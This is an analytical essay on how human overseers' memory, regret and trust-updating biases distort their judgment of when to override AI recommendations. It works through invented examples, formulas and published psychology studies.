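The box game gives a rough idea of how much selective memory could distort an overseer's view of her own record. The overseer in the invented example made 20 overrides, 8 right and 12 wrong. Suppose she has learned every outcome and remembers 70% of the right overrides and 63% of the wrong ones. On average, she will remember 5.6 successes and 7.6 failures, a success rate of about 43%, compared with her true rate of 40%.

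This would not change what she should do. She would believe that the AI was right in 57% of the disputed cases when it was right in 60%, but both figures are above half, so overriding would not raise accuracy in either case. Her overrides would have to be right between about 47% and 50% of the time for these recall rates, 70% for successes and 63% for failures, to make her wrongly believe that overriding raised accuracy. Some real overseers may be near that range. In the trauma study, the radiologists were right in 68 of the 144 cases in which they and the AI differed. At these recall rates, they would have been right in almost exactly 50% of the cases they remembered.

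Over twenty cases, an error of three percentage points is much smaller than the uncertainty due to chance. That uncertainty shrinks as cases accumulate, but the bias from selective memory remains. After 2,000 overrides with the same success rate, chance would account for an error of about two points in either direction, while selective memory would still add almost three points in her favour. A long career would therefore not correct the bias unless she could consult something more reliable than her memory.

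The estimated effect would be larger if it were based on the grid game, in which players recalled about 62% of their misses. If the overseer remembered 62% of her wrong overrides and all of her right ones, her remembered success rate would be 52%, and she would wrongly conclude that her overrides helped. However, the grid game did not test whether people remember all their successes, because players had to uncover every black square to finish the first round.

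The calculation also assumes that a forgotten override drops out of the count. In the box game, players had to name some box, so a forgotten choice became a false memory of another one. With only two options, an overseer who misremembers an override will remember it as an acceptance, and vice versa. She will think she caught one of the AI's mistakes if she misremembers a missed override, and that she wrongly rejected good advice if she misremembers a correct acceptance. Because the example contains 68 correct acceptances and only 12 missed overrides, even a low rate of such errors could make her record look worse than it was.

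The game also differs from real oversight in ways that call for caution. The players were recalling trivial choices from a few minutes earlier, and they saw each set of boxes again before they answered. An overseer thinking about last month's cases may have no such reminder. A doctor whose wrong override harms a patient might remember it for years, and some research suggests that people remember the answers they regret changing particularly well. If she remembered her failures better than her successes, she would underrate her overrides instead of overrating them.

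### Whose idea was it?

An overseer who uses AI must also remember which conclusions were hers and which came from the system. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people who wrote down ideas for addressing problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words and then expanded each into a sentence. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and used a chatbot for the rest. They had to copy the chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, then did the same for the wording.

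The table shows how often people were right about the idea. The last column gives the share of ideas they claimed as their own, calculated from these figures.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Claimed the idea as their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 21% |

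When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed most of the AI's ideas as their own. They attributed only 37.7% of those ideas correctly, and random guessing between the two possible answers would have done better, so they were not just guessing. They seem to have inferred where an idea came from partly from who had written the sentence. When the AI had written it, the share of the AI's ideas that people claimed fell from 62% to 21%, and the share of their own ideas that they claimed fell from 92% to 64%. Who wrote the sentence therefore affected their answers almost as much as who had the idea.

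The 92.4% is therefore also too high as a measure of memory. Someone who always credited the idea to whoever wrote the sentence would score 100% when the idea and sentence came from the same source and 0% when they didn't. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised. Remembering the source was difficult because participants saw only the sentence and had to think back to a few keywords behind it.

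When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people were about as confident about the idea's source when they were wrong as when they were right. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves.

A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis and writes it up in her own words may remember it a week later as her own. If she misremembers the AI's right and wrong answers as her own equally often, her estimate of its accuracy won't necessarily change, but she will underestimate how often she follows it. She may then tell her hospital that she rarely relies on the system when she relies on it every day.

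Overrides may be easier to remember than acceptances. Zindulka and colleagues draw on a theory that people identify the source of a memory from details such as its context and the mental effort involved. The disagreement in an override could provide more of those details. If so, an overseer would remember a disproportionate share of the cases where she overrode the AI. In the invented example, she would think the system is right 60% of the time, not 80%. The experiment did not test this, because nobody in it overrode anything and the ideas had no right answers.

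### When the AI's account changes the memory of the case

To judge an old override fairly, an overseer also has to remember the case itself, because her reasons came from it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested whether an inaccurate summary can change what people remember seeing. Clubic reports 331 volunteers, and Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the analysis included 328 of them. The volunteers watched an animation in which a car reaches a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary written by ChatGPT, but the researchers had changed the sign in some copies. The researchers then asked everyone to disregard the summary and name the sign they remembered from the video.

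Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the altered one. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* concludes that more than half of the people who read the altered summary had acquired a false memory, but this overstates the effect. About 16% of people got the sign wrong even after reading an accurate summary, so some of those who read the altered one would have been wrong anyway.

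A better estimate comes from a simple model in which a share *f* of readers repeat whatever sign the summary mentions, while the rest answer from memory or guess and are right with probability *a*. The share of right answers should then be *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* after an accurate summary and (1 − *f*)*a* after a misleading one. The difference between the two is *f*, so the model suggests that about 39% of readers adopted the summary's version and that the rest were right about 73% of the time. Some of those who adopted it may never have noticed the sign in the video, in which case the summary filled a gap in their memory rather than replacing what they remembered.

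Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not significantly protect them from its errors. TecnoAndroid reports that among misled readers, 46.3% were right if they believed an AI had written it and 43.4% if they believed a person had. People's general trust in AI was also unrelated to how well they did. An overseer might therefore judge the system's accuracy realistically and still remember its mistakes as fact.

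Clubic connects this to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output and know about the tendency to trust automation too much. The experiment only partly tests that safeguard, because knowing that an AI wrote a text is different from knowing that people tend to believe such texts too readily, and the participants were not trained to look for errors.

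Summaries may not always have such a strong effect. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than others, and the difference could have been due to chance. A misleading chatbot had a clearer effect. volny.centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* explains that later information has more influence as the original memory ages, so the delay in Sim's experiment may have made her participants easier to mislead.

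The researchers also altered the road sign themselves. Sim and her colleagues separately checked 20 summaries by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and found errors in every one. The most striking error was that 19 did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. Someone who had watched the accident would probably notice that omission, but a wrong road sign is easier to miss. The experiment does not show how often an unaltered summary would contain a mistake like the wrong sign and lead readers to remember it as fact.

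For an overseer, this effect could work against the flattering one in the box game. A doctor might override an AI because of something she saw when she examined the patient, then read a summary the next day in which the AI describes the symptom wrongly. If she adopts its version, she will forget why she disagreed, and a correct override may start to look like a mistake. A radiologist can recheck the X-ray, but the doctor may have only her own notes, if she wrote down what she saw before reading the summary.

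## Is a wrong override remembered and regretted more than a missed one?

The overseer in the invented example made 12 wrong overrides and 12 missed overrides. Each meant one fewer correct answer, so she has no reason to give either kind more weight. But she will probably start accepting more of the AI's recommendations if the wrong overrides bother her more and she remembers them longer, and she will probably start rejecting more if this is true of the missed overrides. Psychologists have studied this kind of imbalance in exams, game shows and gambling. Only one of the studies below involves advice from an AI, and its participants only imagined making their decisions.

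### Regret over acting and over doing nothing

People usually regret a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues compare this to switching supermarket checkout lines and watching the old line speed ahead. Shoppers who stay in a slow line lose just as much time but seem to remember it less. One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not having acted than to imagine an action they never took.

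The pattern can reverse after a bad result. In four experiments, people attributed more regret to action than to inaction if the earlier result was good or if there was none, but more to inaction if it was bad. After a failure, people expect a sensible person to change something. A radiologist who has just caught the AI in two mistakes may therefore regret accepting a third more than making a wrong override.

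Psychologists have also argued since 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short run and their inactions more in the long run. Silicon Canals reports that Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans. Three supported the pattern, with weaker effects than in 1994. In the fourth, which covered people's own recent and lifelong regrets, the balance between action and inaction was nearly the same for both. It is also unclear whether people would remember a missed fracture the way they remember the things they wish they had done with their lives.

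### Changing an answer in an exam

A student who changes a test answer departs from an existing judgment, much as an overseer does when she overrides an AI. Most students think changing answers is a bad idea. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, argue that students think so because changing a right answer to a wrong one is so annoying that they remember it.

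The researchers examined the psychology exams of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Yet the students believed that a change was most likely to produce a wrong answer. Wirtz and colleagues add that none of the 33 studies in a review found that changing answers lowered people's scores.

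Students chose to make these changes, presumably because they had noticed a misread question or remembered something useful. The figures are not evidence that they would gain by changing many more answers. Likewise, an overseer whose overrides are usually right should keep making them, but she can't infer that the recommendations she accepts should be overridden too.

The researchers asked one group of students to imagine an important exam. The students rated changing a right answer as much more regrettable, foolish and avoidable than keeping a wrong one after considering the right one. Another group spent half an hour answering real questions from university entrance tests. When they were unsure, they could mark two answers and say which had been their first instinct. They did better when they switched than when they stuck with their first answer, but they remembered doing better when they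 stuck with it.

Memory is hard to judge when people have experienced different numbers of successes and failures, so the researchers also staged a mock game show in which both strategies produced the same number of right and wrong answers. Participants watched a contestant who either always kept the first answer or always switched. They found the switching contestant more frustrating to watch, remembered switching as less helpful, and rated it lower. Participants who were more frustrated tended to remember the strategy as more harmful, and those who remembered more harm tended to rate the strategy lower.

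That chain fits the researchers' explanation, but part of it could be reversed. About three in four students already believe that changing answers lowers scores. Some participants may have started with that belief and reconstructed the contestant's record to match, as the players in the box game seem to have reconstructed their own choices. Helpful changes were also about twice as common as harmful ones, so a student who compared the two would have to remember the harmful ones more than twice as readily for memory alone to create the belief. Exam guides that warn against changing answers probably contribute to the belief too.

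### Sticking and switching with three doors

On exam questions, students' knowledge affects both their first answers and their changes. Researchers avoid this problem with the Monty Hall puzzle, which is based on an American game show and named after its host. A prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. The player may then keep the original door or switch to the remaining one. The first choice is right one time in three, and opening a losing door doesn't change that, so switching wins two times in three.

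Most people in the Monty Hall dilemma stick with their first door. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites rates of 79% to 87% from research in different cultures. Players typically think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, so they see no advantage in switching. But if they thought the odds were even, they should have no strong preference for sticking either.

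Regret may explain why people prefer to keep their first choice. In one Monty Hall experiment that Saenen and colleagues review, participants told to rely on their feelings switched doors less than others did. In another, participants switched more if a computer had picked their first door at random than if they had picked it themselves. People seem to dislike abandoning a choice more when they made it themselves.

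Petrocelli and Harris (2011), in *Learning Inhibition in the Monty Hall Problem*, tested whether this affects what people learn from experience. Of these studies, it is the closest to a job in which someone repeatedly overrides an AI. Forty-seven students played 60 rounds and wrote down their thoughts after losing. They were more likely to think about what they could have done differently after losing by switching than after losing by sticking, and such thoughts often led them to stick next time. Afterwards, they overestimated how often they had switched and lost. Students who had more of these thoughts were less likely to learn that switching wins more often, and their distorted memory of the results statistically accounted for the link.

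People could overestimate how often they switched and lost simply because it was the rarest result. Someone who switches in 24 of 60 rounds should win about 16 of those and lose about 8, and in the 36 rounds where she sticks, she should win about 12 and lose about 24. People who have only a vague idea of several counts tend to guess too high for the smallest. This objection doesn't apply to the game-show experiment, because both strategies had the same results. In Petrocelli and Harris's second experiment, thoughts of what might have been were made more prominent for some of the 65 participants, and those people learned less. This is better evidence that such thoughts interfere with learning than the correlation in the first experiment, although the role of memory still rests on a statistical model.

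People can regret changing their minds even when doing so does no harm. In *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013), participants played two bargaining games and a version of the three-door problem against a computer. Those who changed their minds reported much stronger regret than those who did not, although their results were equally good in two experiments and better in the third. People who find a decision difficult may be more likely both to change their minds and to doubt themselves afterwards, which would explain some of this difference even if changing their minds did not itself add to their regret. The games also had results that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so players could always imagine doing better. A lender who overrides an AI to offer a smaller loan might feel similar regret after an acceptable result, but a radiologist whose override finds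 a cancer probably would not.

There is also evidence that people soften their regret over actions by finding something good in the result. In *Commission, Omission and Dissonance Reduction*, Gilovich, Medvec and Chen (1995) set up a three-box version of the game in which every participant won a modest prize. Those who had switched boxes thought the prize was worth more than those who had kept their first choice. The researchers interpret this as a way of reducing the discomfort of having caused one's own disappointment.

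An overseer could do the same after a wrong override. A radiologist who ignores a "normal" tag and recalls a healthy woman may tell herself that the extra tests reassured the woman. She might then remember the case well but learn nothing from it, because she no longer sees it as a mistake. It is harder to find such an excuse when the override led her to miss a cancer. The two results are compatible if switching hurts more at first and people then try harder to justify it. However, the three-box experiment did not test whether people who revalued the prize were more willing to switch again.

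### Mistakes at a blackjack table

The evidence so far comes mostly from students with little at stake. Carlin and Robinson (2009), in *Fear and loathing in Las Vegas*, studied gamblers playing with their own money. In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. She can take another card, and lose her bet at once if it puts her over 21, or stand and hope the dealer does worse. In the 1950s, mathematicians worked out the best decision for every hand, and anyone can look it up.

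An automated system recorded 4,394 blackjack hands, of which players misplayed 423. They were too passive in 339 of those (80%), usually by standing when they should have taken a card, and too aggressive in the other 84. Some of this imbalance is expected, because the best strategy calls for action more often than inaction, which gives players more chances to be too passive. But Carlin and Robinson estimated that only 56% of mistakes would be passive if players were equally likely to err in every situation.

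The most convincing comparison covers only hands worth 13 to 16 without an ace. With these hands, the player either takes a card or stands, and the bet is already fixed, so an aversion to risking more money can't explain the choice. Passive mistakes made up 105 of 122 mistakes, or 86%, against an expected 62%. Players who made passive mistakes at the table also lost more money, about $2.26 for every dollar they won, compared with $1.62 for aggressive mistakes.

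Carlin and Robinson attribute the pattern to players' fear of regretting a card that puts them over 21, but they did not measure regret or memory. Players may instead stand because they want to stay in the round and enjoy watching the dealer play. Carlin and Robinson found no sign that players were more passive in seats where they had longer to wait, but acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out. They also could not follow individual gamblers from hand to hand. If a few timid players made most of the mistakes, the result would be weaker evidence about everyone else.

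This is complicated to apply to AI because people can override a recommendation by doing nothing. The gamblers who wrongly stood did so, if we treat the published strategy as a recommendation. Similarly, a doctor who rejects an AI's advice to operate acts in one sense, by departing from the recommendation, but does nothing to the patient. Carlin and Robinson say in a footnote that their use of "omission bias" does not distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for whatever happens by default, but for an overseer the two can conflict.

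### How the order of judgments could reverse the bias

If people mainly regret switching away from an initial answer, the mistake they regret and remember more should depend on the workflow. When the AI answers first, people switch by overriding it, so they should regret a wrong override more. When they answer first, they switch by giving up their own answer for the AI's, so they should regret wrongly accepting the AI's answer more.

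| Workflow | What counts as switching | Mistake she should regret more | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Overriding the AI | Wrong override | She accepts more often |
| Human-first | Giving up her answer for the AI's | Missed override in which she gave up a right answer | She overrides more often |

This is an inference, because the research on exams and doors involved no AI advice and did not compare the two workflows. Also, some missed overrides in a human-first workflow involve no switch. If the overseer's first answer matches the AI's wrong one, she has no discarded right answer to regret.

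The inference seems safer for human-first workflows. People who had a first door assigned to them switched more than those who had chosen one, so an overseer may be less attached to the AI's answer than to her own, though still somewhat attached to it. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015) report in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* that about half of the participants in one study kept the door that someone else had assigned. Unlike a randomly assigned door, a recommendation from an accurate AI carries information, which is a good reason to accept it.

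Some behaviour in human-first experiments fits the prediction. Spillner's participants were reluctant to give up their first answers even when the AI was right. But they received no feedback, so they could not have been reacting to mistakes they remembered from the experiment. They may have expected to regret switching or simply trusted their own judgment.

In an AI-first workflow, which error an overseer regrets more depends largely on what she regards as the default. If a radiologist sees the AI's tag before she opens an examination but ignores it and forms her own opinion, deferring to the tag would then feel like changing her mind, as in a human-first workflow. If her hospital expects her to follow the AI unless she has a good reason not to, overriding will feel more like an action, and she may worry more about blame if it goes wrong. If the AI has made several obvious mistakes lately,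 overriding may become the expected response, and she may regret a missed override more than a wrong one.

People also have to find out about a mistake before they can regret it. The lender whose AI recommended granting every loan saw all of her missed overrides but none of her wrong ones. The inference about AI-first workflows implies that she will dwell on her wrong overrides, but she doesn't know she has made any. The unpaid loans would push her to override more. In a job like hers, which outcomes she sees could easily matter more than any bias in regret.

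Even with complete feedback, an overseer who vividly remembers her wrong overrides won't necessarily adopt a bad policy. To decide whether overriding improves accuracy, she needs to compare her wrong overrides with her right ones. In the alternative version of the example, she made 14 right overrides and 6 wrong ones. If she remembered all 6 wrong ones, she would have to forget 8 of the right ones before her record looked no better than a coin toss. The bias is more dangerous if she ignores her right overrides and compares only her mistakes. She may then conclude that she should have trusted the AI in the cases that upset her most, but this comparison can't tell her whether overriding helps.

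Experience and higher stakes may weaken the bias. Tubau and colleagues conclude that repeated practice, large rewards or both can help people overcome their reluctance to switch doors. But in one experiment they review, participants who had watched another player win 90% of rounds by switching still switched less than half the time, while those who had watched someone win 90% by keeping their first door kept theirs every time.

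### An experiment with imagined advice

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked people how they would feel after following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. They recruited 366 people through social media and analysed the answers of 212, after excluding those who did not finish, took too little or too much time, or failed a check in the questionnaire. Each participant imagined buying an airline ticket, buying a winter jacket and investing in the stock market. Some read that the advice came from an AI algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

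In the ticket scenario, the adviser always recommended waiting for a lower price. In the missed-override version, the buyer waited, and the price rose from 542 to 778 zloty. In the wrong-override version, the buyer ignored the advice and paid 778 zloty, and then the price fell to 542. Both buyers could have saved the same 236 zloty by making the other choice.

If people regret wrong overrides more, the ticket scenario should have shown it. The advice came before the decision, as in an AI-first workflow, and rejecting it meant acting (buying) while accepting it meant waiting. The jacket scenario had the same structure. Yet average regret was higher after following the advice than after rejecting it, at 4.13 versus 3.98 out of 5 for the ticket and 3.94 versus 3.69 for the jacket. Only the stock-market scenario showed the reverse, with 4.02 after following and 4.33 after rejecting. Stachowicz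 and Idzikowska suggest that rejecting the advice was especially painful there because the investor had missed a large gain.

Over all three scenarios, regret was almost the same after following advice (about 4.03) as after rejecting it (about 4.00), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.707). Regret was slightly higher after following AI advice (4.10) than after rejecting it (3.93), while the order was reversed for human advice (3.96 after following, 4.07 after rejecting). This reversal was only just significant, and neither direct comparison between AI and human advice was significant, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of advice differ in their effect on regret.

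The study was large enough that, judging from its published statistics, the true average difference in these ratings is probably no more than about a fifth of a point in either direction. But the ratings may not have measured regret very well. The score combined two statements, one about wishing the choice had been different and one about feeling responsible. Answers to questions that measure the same thing should rise and fall together. Researchers summarise how closely they do so with Cronbach's alpha, and commonly want at least 0.7. For the regret and disappointment scores, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In any one scenario, that much noise could shrink a real difference, measured in standard deviations, to between half and 70% of its true size.

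People may also find it hard to imagine regret accurately. Someone who reads that she has lost 236 zloty knows she is supposed to be sorry, and average ratings of about 4 out of 5 left limited room for one mistake to be rated worse than the other. But hypothetical questions can't be the whole explanation, because the exam study that asked students to imagine their regret found a large difference. Those students compared the two mistakes, whereas each of Stachowicz and Idzikowska's participants saw only one kind, so people may notice the difference mainly when they can make that comparison.

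On a five-point scale, participants' stated willingness to take advice from the same source next time averaged 3.75 after they rejected right advice and 1.95 after they followed wrong advice. For AI advice alone, the averages were 3.56 and 1.86. The two groups reported almost the same regret, so it is hard to attribute this gap to regret.

The obvious explanation is that the adviser was right in one case and wrong in the other. Participants had reason to prefer the more accurate adviser even if they gave no thought to who had followed or rejected the advice. Stachowicz and Idzikowska recognise that they cannot separate these influences. They also did not measure willingness before the outcome, so the gap could come from gaining confidence in a good adviser, losing it in a bad one, or both.

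A study limited to bad outcomes cannot separate the effect of following advice from the effect of the advice's accuracy. When there are only two options and one is better, anyone who regrets following advice must have received bad advice, and anyone who regrets rejecting it must have received good advice. Researchers also need people who follow good advice and people who reject bad advice. They could then compare all the followers with all the rejecters, since each group would have seen the adviser be right and wrong equally often.

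### Do people dwell on failures or forget them?

The players in the box game remembered slightly fewer of their failures than of their successes, which seems to contradict the exam research. *Myth*, an Association for Psychological Science page about the advice to stick with first answers, describes the vivid memory of wrong changes as part of a general tendency to remember failures especially well. Yet *Neural Correlates of Effective Learning in Experienced Medical Decision-Makers* found that physicians who did badly at learning which treatment worked had learned disproportionately from successes and tended to ignore failures. Nearly half of the physicians performed no better than chance after 64 practice cases. However, people can ignore a failure and still remember it, and the physicians who did well learned from both successes and failures.

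Part of the contradiction arises because the studies compared different memories. Sawa and colleagues compared memories of successes with memories of failures, while Kruger and colleagues focused on two kinds of failure, those that came from switching and those that came from sticking. An overseer could forget more failures than successes and still remember her wrong overrides better than her missed ones. The box game could not test the second comparison, because its players had no first answer or recommendation to depart from.

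But some disagreement remains, because the students who took the entrance-test questions remembered switching as harmful when it had helped them. We would not expect this if people simply forgot their failures. An overseer in an AI-first workflow will override too much if she forgets her wrong overrides and too little if she dwells on them.

The studies also measured memory differently. Sawa asked players to recall individual choices, while Petrocelli and Harris asked participants for totals. A person can have a strong impression that switching usually fails without recalling the specific times it did.

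An experiment could separate the two accounts by having people make the same decisions in both workflows and then testing their memory. Participants might forecast whether prices will rise or fall, with advice from an AI, and learn the result after each forecast. The researchers would have to invent the results so that half of the overrides and half of the acceptances turned out to be right, whatever the participants chose. A week later, participants would see the cases again, mixed with new ones, and say whether they had accepted the advice, overridden it, or did not remember. They would also estimate how many decisions of each kind had gone wrong.

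| If this is true | AI-first workflow | Human-first workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Switching makes a mistake memorable | They remember wrong overrides better than missed ones | They remember missed overrides better than wrong ones |
| People forget failures | They remember right decisions better than both kinds of mistake | The same |

Both could turn out to be true, since the table's first row compares two kinds of mistake and its second row compares mistakes with successes. The human-first comparison should include only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. In the AI-first workflow, the researchers would not know which recommendations participants had disagreed with, and participants might forget an easy acceptance because they had hardly thought about it. They could reduce that problem by asking for a confidence rating with each decision and comparing overrides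 with acceptances that participants were equally unsure about.

Overrides would probably still be rarer than acceptances, and people may remember unusual decisions better whether or not they regret them. If participants remembered right and wrong overrides equally well, rarity or the effort of disagreeing would be a better explanation than regret.

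## How much does one override change later reliance?

An overseer who learns how an override turned out can treat her trust in the AI as a running estimate and correct it after each result:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far her estimate moves towards the latest result. Psychologists call this way of updating the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning.

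The overseer in the invented example at first correctly believes that the AI is right in 60% of the cases where she overrides it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a wrong override raises her trust in the AI on such cases to 64%, and a right one lowers it to 54%. With a rate of 0.3, a wrong override raises it to 72%, and a right one lowers it to 42%. Overriding helps only if the AI is right in less than 50% of these cases, so at a rate of 0.3 a single right override would convince her that her overrides help. At 0.1 it would take two in a row, and at 0.05 it would take four.

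Someone who keeps count of the results is using this formula with a learning rate that shrinks as cases add up. After 20 disputes, the next result gets a weight of only 1 in 21, or about 0.05. With a fixed rate, each new result gets the same weight, so old results fade and recent ones always matter most. At a rate of 0.1, a result loses half its influence after about seven more disputes, and the person's trust stays as uncertain as an average over 19 cases, however long they work. It is sensible to accept this uncertainty if the software changes often, since old results may describe a version that is no longer in use.

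### When being proved right counts for more

So far, the overseer has learned equally from every result. Suppose instead that she uses a rate of 0.3 when a result vindicates her override and 0.1 when it refutes it. The AI is wrong in 40% of the disputes, and each of those results lowers her trust *t* by 0.3*t*. It is right in the other 60%, and each of those raises her trust by 0.1(1 − *t*). Her trust stops drifting when the falls and rises balance:

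0.4 × 0.3*t* = 0.6 × 0.1(1 − *t*)

This gives *t* = 1/3. She comes to believe that the AI is right in a third of the disputes, even though it is right in 60%. If her trust starts at 60%, it will on average fall below 50% after three disputes and to 37% after ten.

More generally, if the AI is right in a share *q* of the disputes, her trust settles where

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (learning rate when the AI is right ÷ learning rate when it is wrong)

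When the rates are equal, *t* equals *q*. Otherwise, only their ratio affects where trust settles, while their size affects how fast it settles and how much it fluctuates. In the example, she will wrongly conclude that her overrides help if an override that proves right counts more than one and a half times as much as one that proves wrong. If it counts three times as much, she will keep overriding until the AI is right in more than 75% of the disputes.

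These rates could arise because she learns more from results that confirm her own choice, or because she learns more from the AI's errors, whatever she chose. Overrides alone cannot show which is true, because when she overrides the AI, its errors always confirm her choice. The two explanations can be told apart only when she disagrees with the AI but follows it anyway. She can identify those cases if she makes her own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

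| How she weighs results | Her trust if she always overrides | Her trust if she always gives way |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 60% | 60% |
| Confirming results count three times as much | 33% | 82% |
| AI errors count three times as much | 33% | 33% |

If trust depends on confirmation, two colleagues could see identical results and one could become convinced that the system is usually wrong, the other that it is nearly always right. More experience would make both surer of the policy they already had. If trust depends on errors instead, both would end up trusting the system too little.

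### Trust measured after every decision

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how trust changed from one decision to the next. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 rounds, tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose, saw the suggestion of an automated image-recognition aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

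| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | In this report's terms | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right override | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Missed override after giving up a right answer | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missed override with no disagreement | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right acceptance after changing answer | +1.9 |
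| Right | Right | Right | Right acceptance with no disagreement | +1.2 |

One override therefore changed trust by about two points if the override was wrong and about four if it was right. These changes are small on a 100-point scale. Feedback came within seconds, so people did not have to remember a case for weeks or wait for its outcome, as they usually would.

People may lose trust in an aid faster than they build it mainly because they start with a lot of it. Yang and colleagues conclude that an aid's failures affect trust more than its successes, and trust does fall more than it rises, but the formula produces this pattern even with a single learning rate. Final trust averaged about 70 across the three groups, so it could fall by up to 70 points after an error but rise by only 30 after a success. Given those limits, a fall of 3.7 points and a rise of 1.6 points both imply a learning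 rate of about 0.05, which is roughly the rate that someone who had counted 20 cases should use.

This calculation treats a trust rating as a probability and uses final trust in place of trust before each decision, so it can't show that the two rates were exactly equal. Final trust was also below the aid's true reliability in every group, at 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Errors may have counted somewhat more, or people may just be reluctant to choose the top of a scale labelled "I trust it completely."

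When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if participants had abandoned a right answer for the aid's and by 3.7 if they had kept it. When the aid was right, trust rose by similar amounts whether participants had changed their answer (1.9 points) or not (1.6). The table therefore gives little support to the idea that people learn most from results that confirm their choices. If they did, trust should have fallen more when participants had kept their right answer.

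Yang and colleagues interpret the larger fall as outcome bias, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases and only the final result differed. Part of the difference could arise because people are more likely to follow an aid they already trust, and higher trust has further to fall. But to explain the whole gap, trust would have to be about a third higher before the missed overrides than before the correct ones. That is a large difference for an experiment where trust usually moved by a few points at a time, so participants probably did blame the aid for misleading them. Overseers may therefore forgive an AI's mistake more readily when they catch it than when they act on it.

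Yang and colleagues also report a contrast effect, in which people judge something partly by comparison with what is next to it. Participants' trust in the aid rose more when it was right and they had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when both had been right from the start (1.2). Yang and colleagues call this a bias, but it may be reasonable. Someone learns more about the aid when it contradicts her and turns out to be right than when it agrees with her and is right, because in the second case she already expected it to be.

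### Learning which recommendations to trust

A single trust rating cannot describe an overseer who believes the AI when it sounds certain and doubts it otherwise. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence. Each of 200 online participants completed 50 rounds. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its stated confidence. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

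The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In the standard group, it was usually right when its confidence was above 50% and wrong when it was below. In the overconfident group the dividing line was at about 75%, and in the underconfident group at about 25%. In the last group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher.

People learned quickly. In the first three groups, they judged the AI correctly in 55% to 62% of the first ten rounds and 86% to 88% of the last ten. In the reversed group they began below chance, at 42%, and reached 69%.

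To explain this, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 50%:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how much the person attends to the AI's stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between the result and the person's estimate, as in the simple formula. The change in *w* is also larger when the stated confidence is further from 50%. Both parameters have separate learning rates for rounds the AI got right and rounds it got wrong.

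In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. At the start, a participant who saw the AI report 60% confidence would have thought it about 70% likely to be right. By the end, she would have thought it about 32% likely to be right at 60% confidence and almost certain to be right at 90%. Her trust had fallen for some recommendations and risen for others, which a single rating could not show.

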